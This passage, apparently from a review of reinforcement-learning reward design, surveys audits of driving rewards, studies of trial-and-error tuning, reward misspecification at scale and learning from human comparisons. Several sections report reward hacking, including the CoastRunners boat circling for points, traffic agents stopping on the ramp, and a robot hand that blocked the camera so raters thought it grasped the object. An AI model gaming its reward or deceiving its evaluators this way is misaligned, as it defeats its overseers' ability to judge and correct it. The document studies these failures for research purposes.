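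Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with how the trained car drove. This may be why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. But the designer corrects only the faults that appear with one algorithm and one length of training. If the team then uses the finished reward to compare several algorithms, the comparison favours the one used for tuning.

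*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same habit outside driving. The researchers surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had used trial and error to design their latest one. Thirteen had changed a reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had found a loophole. Fifteen had started from a reward function that someone else had written, so a reward tuned to one learner may well be reused with another.

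The survey is small, and its respondents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of designers who use trial and error could be as low as three quarters. The survey and the audit also aren't fully independent, since three researchers worked on both. Booth and colleagues say the audit found trial and error in all the publications it covered, but only eight of the 19 teams had described their process. Still, both sources suggest that trial and error is common. Neither measures how much harm it does, which Booth and colleagues examine in a separate study of 30 experts.

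The audit's clearest result on reproducibility is that only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a run. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other teams for the missing details, which the teams didn't always know. The CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99, and another first author didn't know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted.

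Discounting can reverse a result. If the hypothetical car with a crash penalty of 1,000 drives at 60 kilometres an hour, with ten time steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it crashes at the halfway point after 300 steps. By then, discounting has reduced the penalty to about 49 points. The progress up to that point is worth about 158, so the crash trip earns roughly +109 instead of the undiscounted −500. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting because they were judging the task that each reward described, but nearly all the cars were trained with discounting, which made a distant crash count for less.

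The one fully described reward also failed the parked-car test, giving a return of 16,900 for the crash and 0 for staying parked. A complete description lets other people rebuild a reward, including its faults. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details tend to have more design faults, but they haven't tested this.

### Prototypes and lenient penalties

One reply to the audit is that these cars were research prototypes. Five of the ten teams trained theirs in the CARLA simulator and a sixth used the racing game, so their crashes hurt nobody. Knox and colleagues say they consider the work excellent in many ways and don't want to condemn it.

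Designers also have a practical reason to use lenient penalties. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 2 million points and a half-trained car completes 999 trips out of 1,000. Its average return is about −1,000 points per trip, so it does better by staying parked, which gives it no more practice.

Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a better policy, or training with a small penalty that grows as the car improves. In the example, the penalty could start at 1,000, which makes driving worthwhile once a third of trips succeed, and rise to its true size of 2 million. This answers the argument in principle, but they leave it to future work to show that cars can learn this way.

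The designer would still need a reason to choose 2 million. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and some outcomes already have prices. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If one crash in 200 were fatal (an invented figure), deaths alone would add $58,000 to the average cost of a crash, and trips worth $20 each would be justified only if at most one in 2,900 ended in a crash.

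Other outcomes are hard to measure in any unit. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second car for their own commutes, but both cars would earn the same average reward if only progress were rewarded.

### Later reviews of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar weaknesses. Most of the papers they reviewed added up the reward terms. Nine papers left out passenger comfort, and no paper adapted its reward to the driving context. At least seven of the papers also appear in the earlier audit, so the evidence is only partly new. The review describes and classifies rewards but doesn't calculate returns for parked or crashing cars, so it can't show whether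 newer rewards would pass that test.

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that people have to apply the eight checks by hand, and they consider it impractical to verify manually whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They propose building automatic checks that use software to generate critical traffic situations. The parked-car test is easier to apply by hand because it needs only two trips, but this also means it can miss a fault that appears only at a busy junction.

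*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tabulates the reward terms in papers that use CARLA. One term is a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. Whether this is a flaw depends on the other terms and their weights, so counting terms can't show how many of these reward functions are faulty.

People's comparisons can also help audit a written reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The paper warns that the metric can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. For example, an owner who has seen only her robot's quick runs, and none of its breakages, could approve a reward function she would later regret.

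### The boat race and other case reports

Case reports describe individual failures in more detail. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) covers the boat on Taylor's list, which was controlled by an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

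In a boat-racing game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The problem would have been obvious from watching a single race, but not from the score alone.

Accounts of the case disagree about what went wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI describes them as the game's ordinary score and says the mistake was using that score to measure racing. The difference affects the remedy, because a designer can remove a shaping reward and keep the true reward, but here there was no separate reward for finishing. The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of AI failures, lists the case as a problem that arose after deployment, although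 the agent was a research experiment.

Anyone who counts entries across such catalogues could therefore count this boat several times. A larger problem is that catalogues leave out the rewards that worked. Fifty failures among 100 reward functions would be far more worrying than fifty among 100,000. The audit gives a better idea of how common faults are, because Knox and colleagues chose papers by topic and venue and then counted both passes and failures. But their rates apply to published research on driving up to about 2020 and may not hold for other tasks or for rewards that companies keep private.

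OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That is plausible, since almost anyone would prefer a boat that finishes, but the post reports no experiment that tested it. The audit doesn't test it either, because it covers rewards that people wrote by hand and has no matching group of cars that learned the same tasks from comparisons or corrections. Seven failures out of nine are evidence against those handwritten rewards, but they don't show that a learned reward would have passed.

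The parked-car test would work just as well on a reward model, because it needs only the returns of the two trips. Knox and colleagues also recommend their checks for learned rewards, but they see no obvious way to fully evaluate a learned reward when nobody knows the true reward.

### Reward Reports

Better documentation would address the omissions that Knox and colleagues found. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that designers keep a running record of what a system optimises and why. The record covers their assumptions, the alternatives they considered, the evidence that would change their minds and every later revision. The Interconnects newsletter post *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a white paper that recommends such reports for any real-world system.

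For the delivery robot, the first entry might record that the engineer chose a breakage penalty of 50 because the robot knocked the vase over one time in ten. A later entry could give a new floor, a different risk and a lower penalty. Someone moving the robot to another building would know which figure to measure again. An ordinary description of the finished system would include the latest penalty but not the trial and error behind it.

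Gilbert and colleagues also want the reports to cover systems that learn from their users. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and their other examples are a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control. For a reward learned from comparisons, a useful report would have to include who made the comparisons, what they saw and what instructions they had, because a second team could not repeat the procedure without these details.

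Gilbert and colleagues wrote these examples themselves and keep a public collection that others can contribute to. The examples show that the format suits very different systems, but not whether a second team could rebuild a system from its report or whether writing a report leads designers to choose better rewards.

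## Controlled studies of people designing reward functions

A published reward function doesn't show what its designer tried first, or how it would have worked with another algorithm. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, set up a task small enough that thousands of reward functions could be tested on it, and then watched 30 people design their own.

### Four numbers in a grid

The task is a shorter version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used. A meal prevents hunger for one step, and a thirsty agent can't eat. Each run lasts 200 steps, and thirst returns with a one in ten chance on each step. The task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

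As before, a reward function consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1] in that order. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously make endless drinking the best policy. They report testing the remaining 5,196, though the exclusion rule as printed would leave only 3,996.

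They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Each agent's score was the total number of steps it spent without hunger over 2,000 training runs, so rewards that helped agents learn quickly led to higher scores.

They then asked whether a reward that works in one learning context works in others. Let M(*r*, D) be the average task metric of agents that learn from reward *r* in a set of contexts D. A reward *r*₁ is overfit to a narrow set D₁ if some other reward *r*₂ exists such that

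M(*r*₁, D₁) > M(*r*₂, D₁) and M(*r*₁, D) < M(*r*₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts in which people might use the reward. In words, *r*₁ wins where the designer tuned it and loses elsewhere.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards in each of two contexts and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

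Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 54 per cent of pairs. The other changes of discount factor gave 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. The researchers also compared four algorithms using 107 rewards that people had written by hand. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth reached 0.25.

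Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because an average over ten agents is imprecise and noise pulls tau towards zero. The researchers singled out one reward because its scores were so far apart, at 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but smaller than first measured. Ranking the rewards twice in the same context would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

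The results for individual rewards are firmer, because the researchers retrained some of them 1,000 times. These are the average scores of three rewards, calculated from the midpoints of the published intervals:

| Reward | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 9,000 | 96,000 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 101,000 |

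A researcher who compared the two discount factors using the first reward would conclude that 0.99 is ten times better. The second reward would lead to the opposite conclusion, and the third would show almost no difference. The choice of reward can also change the result when researchers compare two algorithms, or remove a component of one to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, a drop in performance after removing it may only mean that the reward no longer fits the learner.

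The third reward in the table also gives some reason for optimism. It came first at a discount factor of 0.99, and with 1,000 agents it did at least as well as the supposed winners at 0.8 and 0.5. But when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, it scored about 54,000, while the best reward at that rate scored 77,000. Some rewards work better across different contexts than others, and a designer can find out which only by testing them in several.

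Booth and colleagues recommend that researchers define two reward functions, a fixed one that states the problem and an adjustable one that helps a particular algorithm learn. A fair comparison would then tune the second for each algorithm and judge all the algorithms by the first.

### Thirty people and one hour

For the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities who had researched or used reinforcement learning, or had passed an in-depth class on it. The researchers call these participants experts, though seven were undergraduates. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud as they worked and submitted their best combination at the end. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

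The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as much as one following the best policy for the task metric. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53 per cent) had written rewards that would lead a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in at least one layout.

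Trial and error could easily miss this fault. The corners changed at random with each new agent and were opposite in a third of the possible layouts, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing the hard, opposite-corner layout.

The 68 per cent figure for overfitting is less reliable. It refers to 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues tested all of each person's rewards with three algorithms at standard settings. They counted the final choice as overfit if, with any of the three, an earlier reward led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, which is only four steps per run. They didn't test the rewards with the algorithm and settings each person had chosen, so the results can't show whether the final reward worked better with those. When they averaged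 over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46 per cent.

Some individual cases are still striking. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored 1,031.

### Why sensible-looking numbers fail

In the recordings, most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, which may explain the invalid rewards. One of them reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), that having drunk is better than having eaten (0.3 against −0.35), and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst (−1.0). The learning algorithm adds the numbers up, so numbers that rank the states sensibly can still be invalid as rewards.

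Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst always returns after ten meals, though in the real task it returns at random. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 on the way to the food, 10 × 1.0 while eating, and 9 × −1.0 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of 3.7 points in 28 steps. If it stays at the water for 28 steps, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points, so the best policy is never to eat. Booth and colleagues found that this participant's reward led the agent to drink forever.

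If being only hungry earns 0 instead of 0.3, the round trip earns 1 point and staying put earns nothing, so the agent goes to eat. The four states are still ranked in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine the behaviour. The behaviour also depends on the distance to food. With food three steps away, the agent goes to eat even under the original reward, because over 16 steps the trip earns 7.9 points and staying put earns 4.8.

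Only 30 per cent of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate. One warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Comparisons of whole runs should make this mistake less likely, because a person who sees a run with ten meals next to a run with none doesn't have to add anything up. Ratings of single actions don't have this advantage. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts giving an agent feedback also judged the immediate step. Their own study had no group that used comparisons, so it can't show how many of the 16 would have done better with them.

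They also studied only one task, whose metric was known and easy to state. Almost all participants (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric. The plain metric was the best of the 107 handwritten rewards for two of the algorithms, but it had done very poorly with the learner that Singh and colleagues used.

### The same reward with a stronger agent

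Trial and error removes only the faults that the current agent reveals, and a more capable agent may reveal others. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine flawed rewards for a video game and for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different quantity to measure the right goal, and one measured the goal in only part of the area. The researchers made the agents' neural networks up to 10,000 times larger and compared the reward used in training with the true one.

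In one case the goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 cars on a highway travel at 30 metres a second, and everyone slows to 27 when another car merges. If the car merges, the average speed is 27. If it stops on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6, so the reward is higher even though that car never completes its commute. In the simulation, agents with small networks learned to merge, and agents with larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

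Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true reward as the agents became more capable, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. These counts say little about how often ordinary rewards fail, since Pan and colleagues set out to write flawed ones. In the video game, a reward for surviving without shooting worked well, because larger networks flew better and scored more points. (Some agents also found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.)

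The results are more useful as a warning about testing. In most cases the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated, even in agents that exploited the difference, so checking the correlation would have given a designer little reason to worry. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector they report did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

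So a reward can be fully published and still produce a different kind of behaviour when someone reuses it with a larger network.

### One environment at a time

Many of the rewards in the grid study worked in one layout and failed in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and left it to a program to combine them. The program treats each written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that

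P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × R)

where R is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The exact numbers matter only through the behaviour they lead to.

In the delivery robot example, any breakage penalty above 40 sends the robot the long way round the original room. In a second room, the risk to the vase is half as large, so the threshold is 80. If the owner wants the detour in the first room and the direct route in the second, her engineer might write a penalty of 50 for the first and 20 for the second. The two penalties are inconsistent, but each produces the right route in its room. Together they imply that the true penalty lies between 40 and 80. In a third room, the program would use the average of the plausible values.

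Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of finding one reward for all of them. In the first study, 30 online workers used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds. The second used a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, people who designed rewards separately took 51.4 per cent less time and rated the process 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. In new environments, the gap between the return from their rewards and the best possible return was 69.8 per cent smaller.

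In further experiments, the average gains were smaller (25.7 per cent less time and a 43.6 per cent smaller shortfall). The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as the usual method.

In the grid study, participants saw the path that the true reward produces and had to find weights that reproduced it. This tested whether they could translate known behaviour into weights, which is easier than deciding what the behaviour should be. Everyone used the separate method first. Ratner and colleagues think this may have put it at a slight disadvantage, but people may equally have been tired when they reached the other method. The robots planned their paths directly from the reward, and a reward that suits a planner could be a poor one for an agent that learns by trial and error.

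### Scoring a reward against an expert's choices

Designers could also get a warning before they train anything. The metric from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes pairs of runs that a person has compared, works out which run in each pair has the higher return under the proposed reward, and calculates

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

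P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is again Kendall's tau, in the version that allows for ties. If the reward and the person rank 12 of 15 pairs the same way and 3 in opposite ways, the score is 9/15 = 0.6. If one of the 12 becomes a tie under the reward, the score falls to 8/√(14 × 15), or about 0.55.

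Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners with a master's degree or a doctorate tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. The weights covered distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of the two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

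After each change of weights, every participant saw the new return of both runs in every pair. Six also saw the alignment score. Nobody trained an agent during the session, so the participants could not see how an agent trained on their reward would behave. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the lander touched the pad with at least one leg over 125 attempts.

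The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. Participants who saw the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower on a standard questionnaire (2.81 against 4.07). But they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group.

These results are encouraging, but the study was very small and success rates varied widely within each group. Without the score, four of the five rewards never produced a landing on the pad and the fifth succeeded 99 per cent of the time. With it, three rewards succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, and the others reached 60, 17 and 0 per cent. If one more reward in the smaller group had worked as well as the fifth, that group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helps, and a two-sided test would roughly double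 it.

The alignment score was low for some faulty rewards but not for others. Two participants, one from each group, gave the distance term the wrong sign, so their landers earned points for moving away from the pad. Both rewards had low alignment scores (0.41 and 0.42), and neither produced any landings on the pad. The participant who could see the score accepted this reward after 16 adjustments. Another participant with access to the score rewarded only safe landings and set the other seven weights to zero. That reward scored 0.73 but led to success only 17 per cent of the time, probably because an untrained lander almost never lands safely and so has little to learn from. A reward can rank finished runs correctly, which is what the score measures, and still be hard for an agent to learn from.

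The study also depended on a single expert, who preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by an inevitable crash, because the quick crash saves fuel. Someone else might prefer the hover, which would give the same weights a different score. The success rate is a more independent measure because it counts landings on the pad, but the expert had also been told to look for landing accuracy. Muslimani and colleagues didn't repeat the study with a second expert, so it is unclear how much the results would change.

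### Letting an algorithm choose the weights

After watching people make dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues had an algorithm do the tuning. The alignment score is unsuitable for this because it stays flat until a pair changes order, so small changes to the weights give the algorithm no direction. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, uses the loss

loss = 1 − average of *y* · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

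where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function reacts. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

The Soft-TAC loss differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats answers that contradict the model. Suppose the model gives one run 10 points more than another, but the person prefers the other. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is almost exactly 2, its maximum, and barely changes if the gap shrinks a little, so the algorithm in effect ignores that answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is about 10, and the answer still has a large effect on the weights. Ignoring the answer helps if it was a mistake but does harm if the person was right.

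Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers don't change the best solution if each answer is more likely right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct answers. The proof holds as α grows without limit, but the experiments used α = 1.

Soft-TAC used the expert's 148 comparisons to learn reward weights for Lunar Lander. Agents trained with those weights succeeded 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with the usual loss, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC's result was similar to that of the people who had seen the alignment score, and significantly better than that of the people who hadn't. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's built-in, hand-written reward function succeeded every time.

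The handwritten rewards also outperformed the learned ones in two simulated robot tasks, where the learned rewards were neural networks trained on ratings from six or seven people. On the hopping robot task, Soft-TAC reached an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for the built-in reward. This comparison favours the built-in reward because that same reward was used to measure success. The Lunar Lander result doesn't have this problem and suggests that a well-tuned handwritten reward can be hard to beat.

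The last experiments aimed to produce different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, a program compared two runs at a time and marked the one with the shorter lap time as better, and the algorithm learned a single weight, for progress along the track. The default weight was 1. The usual loss lowered it to 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7 and cut the average lap from 276 seconds to 271.

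People ranked videos of races for aggressive and timid driving, which gave 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC learned a weight for overtaking and a penalty for collisions from these comparisons. For the aggressive style, it set the overtaking weight to 2.7 and the collision penalty to nearly zero. For the timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and the collision penalty to 2.4. The aggressive cars tried to overtake more often than the timid ones and finished in better positions, but they also hit other cars and left the track more often.

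A small number of comparisons therefore steered the cars in the intended direction, though imprecisely. Compared with cars trained on the default reward, the aggressive cars had more collisions and left the track more often, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher. For every method, the researchers chose which trained policies to evaluate by how strongly they showed the intended style, which probably makes all the styles look more distinct than they are.

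The default reward wasn't designed to produce either style, so beating it isn't evidence that comparisons steer better than handwritten weights. A designer who wanted timid driving could have raised the collision penalty and removed the overtaking bonus by hand. Muslimani and colleagues didn't test this with a group of people in Gran Turismo. With only two weights to set, people might have needed fewer than 50 attempts.

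## Experiments on learning from human comparisons

In the Gran Turismo experiments, comparisons only set the weights of reward terms that designers had already written. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to learn the whole reward function in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Agents can need thousands of hours of practice on such tasks, far more than a person could watch and rate.

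### Clips, answers and a reward model

The agent starts by acting at random. A program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip or declares a tie. If they answer "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

The program then fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one change. It assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss:

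P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Every answer therefore has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so a single mistake can add at most 3.0 to the loss. Without the change, a mistake about two clips that the model scores 10 points apart would add about 10.

The policy trains on the reward model's output, and the next clips come from the policy's new behaviour. All these steps run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the agent learns from it.

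To decide which pairs to show, the program trains three versions of the reward model on different random samples of the answers. It checks ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the three versions' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random.

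They also removed hints about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped ending a run when a robot fell over, because an agent can learn from the early ending that falling is bad. All the runs were then equally long, so a constant error in the reward at every step could no longer change which behaviour was best.

### Eight robots and seven games

Contractors answered 700 questions for most of the eight robot tasks, which included hopping, running and balancing a pole. One of the researchers answered the questions for two tasks instead. Each answer took three to five seconds. The researchers also trained some agents with a simulated teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and others directly on the true reward.

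With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those that received the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient as the simulated teacher's and equally efficient, depending on the task, except that a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people. The contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot, which seems to have helped more than a similar bonus in the built-in reward.

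Agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward usefully shaped training by rewarding behaviour that usually comes before success. In the published version, they add that the scale of the rewards or their exploration settings might also explain the difference.

There is less evidence from real people than from the simulated teacher. Each human result comes from a single run, while the robot results for the simulated teacher are averaged over five runs. On the hopping task, one contractor departed from the labelling schedule and the robot's progress was irregular.

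The contractors compared clips according to instructions, not their own wishes. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm, they were told to prefer staying a steady, middling distance from the target over being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. These instructions are reward functions in words, so the experiments tested whether comparisons can convey a known goal to an agent, not whether different people would choose the same goal. Christiano and colleagues published the instructions in full, which helps anyone repeating the procedure.

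The Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. Agents trained with a simulated teacher matched or came close to agents trained on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came near them in Seaquest and Qbert. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human labels did worse because of labelling mistakes, differences between contractors and the uneven pace of their work.

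In Qbert, where a character changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are too confusing to judge. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same work, lists both Qbert and Breakout as games where the method "failed to work at all." The paper describes the Breakout results less negatively, but the scores it gives (20 points, or 50 with enough labels) come from the simulated teacher.

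Human feedback worked best in Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. An agent that drives at random rarely passes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm. It did about as well as an agent trained on the score with a different algorithm, DQN. The advantage of human feedback therefore depended on the learner, as the value of a handwritten reward did in the grid studies.

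### The backflip

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. The researchers answered 900 questions themselves in less than an hour. Each question compared two 1.5-second clips, so they watched about 45 minutes of behaviour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. It learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

For comparison, the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints as computer code. In ordinary notation it is

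reward = *b* × (1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*p* + 0.05*v*)

where *b* is the speed of backward rotation, *h* is the robot's height, *p* is the power its joints put into the movement and *v* is its backward speed. Multiplying by *b* means that height earns nothing unless the robot is also rotating. If *p* and *v* are zero, rotating at a speed of 5 earns 6.5 points per step at a height of 1 and 8 points at a height of 2.

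The robot that trained on this formula also learned to flip, but OpenAI considered the result "a lot less elegant." The formula has no term for landing upright, so a clean landing increases the reward only if it makes the next flip easier. A person comparing two landings can prefer the cleaner one without measuring anything.

The backflip comparison covers only one trick. The same team wrote the formula, gave the feedback and judged both results by eye, in a post presenting its own method. Someone else might have written a better formula in two hours. The hour of feedback also doesn't include the work of building the system that used it. The formula is easier to reproduce, since anyone can copy its few lines. A second team repeating the learned backflip would need the 900 answers or a person willing to give new ones.

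The team also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg in under an hour. They showed the result in a video and didn't pair it with a handwritten reward.

### Keeping level in Enduro

Enduro is a clearer case of steering, because the researchers wanted the car to keep level with the others, which the game's own score discourages. They normally told people to prefer clips in which the car passes others. For what they called "even mode", they told people to prefer clips in which it neither passes nor gets passed, and to accept an empty road.

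After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the car stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each run, though changes in the background sometimes disrupted this.

A written reward for this would need the positions or speeds of the neighbouring cars, but the agent receives only images. A person can judge from a short clip whether two cars are level. A programmer with access to the game's internal data might still have written a formula that worked as well, but the researchers didn't try this. They also didn't report what fraction of the run counted as "substantial", so the result shows that the agent's behaviour changed but not how precisely it was steered.

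### A misleading camera and missing labels

In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and the people comparing clips rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons from the same view would have rewarded the trick again. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Lang and colleagues later described this kind of behavior in theory as deceptive inflation.

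A different failure appeared when the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, which resembles table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. DeepMind explains that an agent continues to explore after the labels stop and reaches situations that nobody has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate to these situations, and training steers the agent towards those where it overestimates the reward.

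If people keep comparing clips, they will soon see an endless rally next to a clip in which the agent scores, and their choice will correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback should continue throughout training. A reward model that worked during training therefore may not work for a new agent that starts from scratch.

### Learning from fewer labels

Continuous feedback is expensive, so later researchers tried to learn more from each answer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed two sources of waste.

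The first is that an untrained agent moves at random, so the early clips are hard to judge and look much alike. Lee and colleagues let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase it earns

reward = ln(distance from the current state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited)

The agent receives a reward of −0.7 for a state whose neighbour is 0.5 away, and 1.4 for a state whose neighbour is 4 away. It therefore looks for unfamiliar states, and the first clips people see show a wider range of behaviour.

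The second is that the algorithms Christiano and colleagues used learn only from the agent's latest experience. Other algorithms reuse stored experience, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change. Lee and colleagues report that the two changes greatly reduced the feedback needed, and that live human feedback prevented an agent from exploiting its reward.

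In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with only ten labelled pairs of clips and use a video model to label thousands more. The model turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that clips that look alike have similar lists. An algorithm then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones and uses the matches to assign the new labels.

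Suppose a teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and clips C and D have no label. The algorithm has one unit of matching weight to distribute. It puts 0.4 on the match between C and A, 0.1 on C and B, 0.1 on D and A, and 0.4 on D and B. The evidence that C is to D as A is to B is then

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible value here is 0.25, so the algorithm gives C a preference strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It drops pairs whose preference strength is too low. The algorithm needs fewer labels because it is built on the assumption that similar-looking clips deserve the same judgement. The robot hand in front of the camera could therefore have fooled it too.

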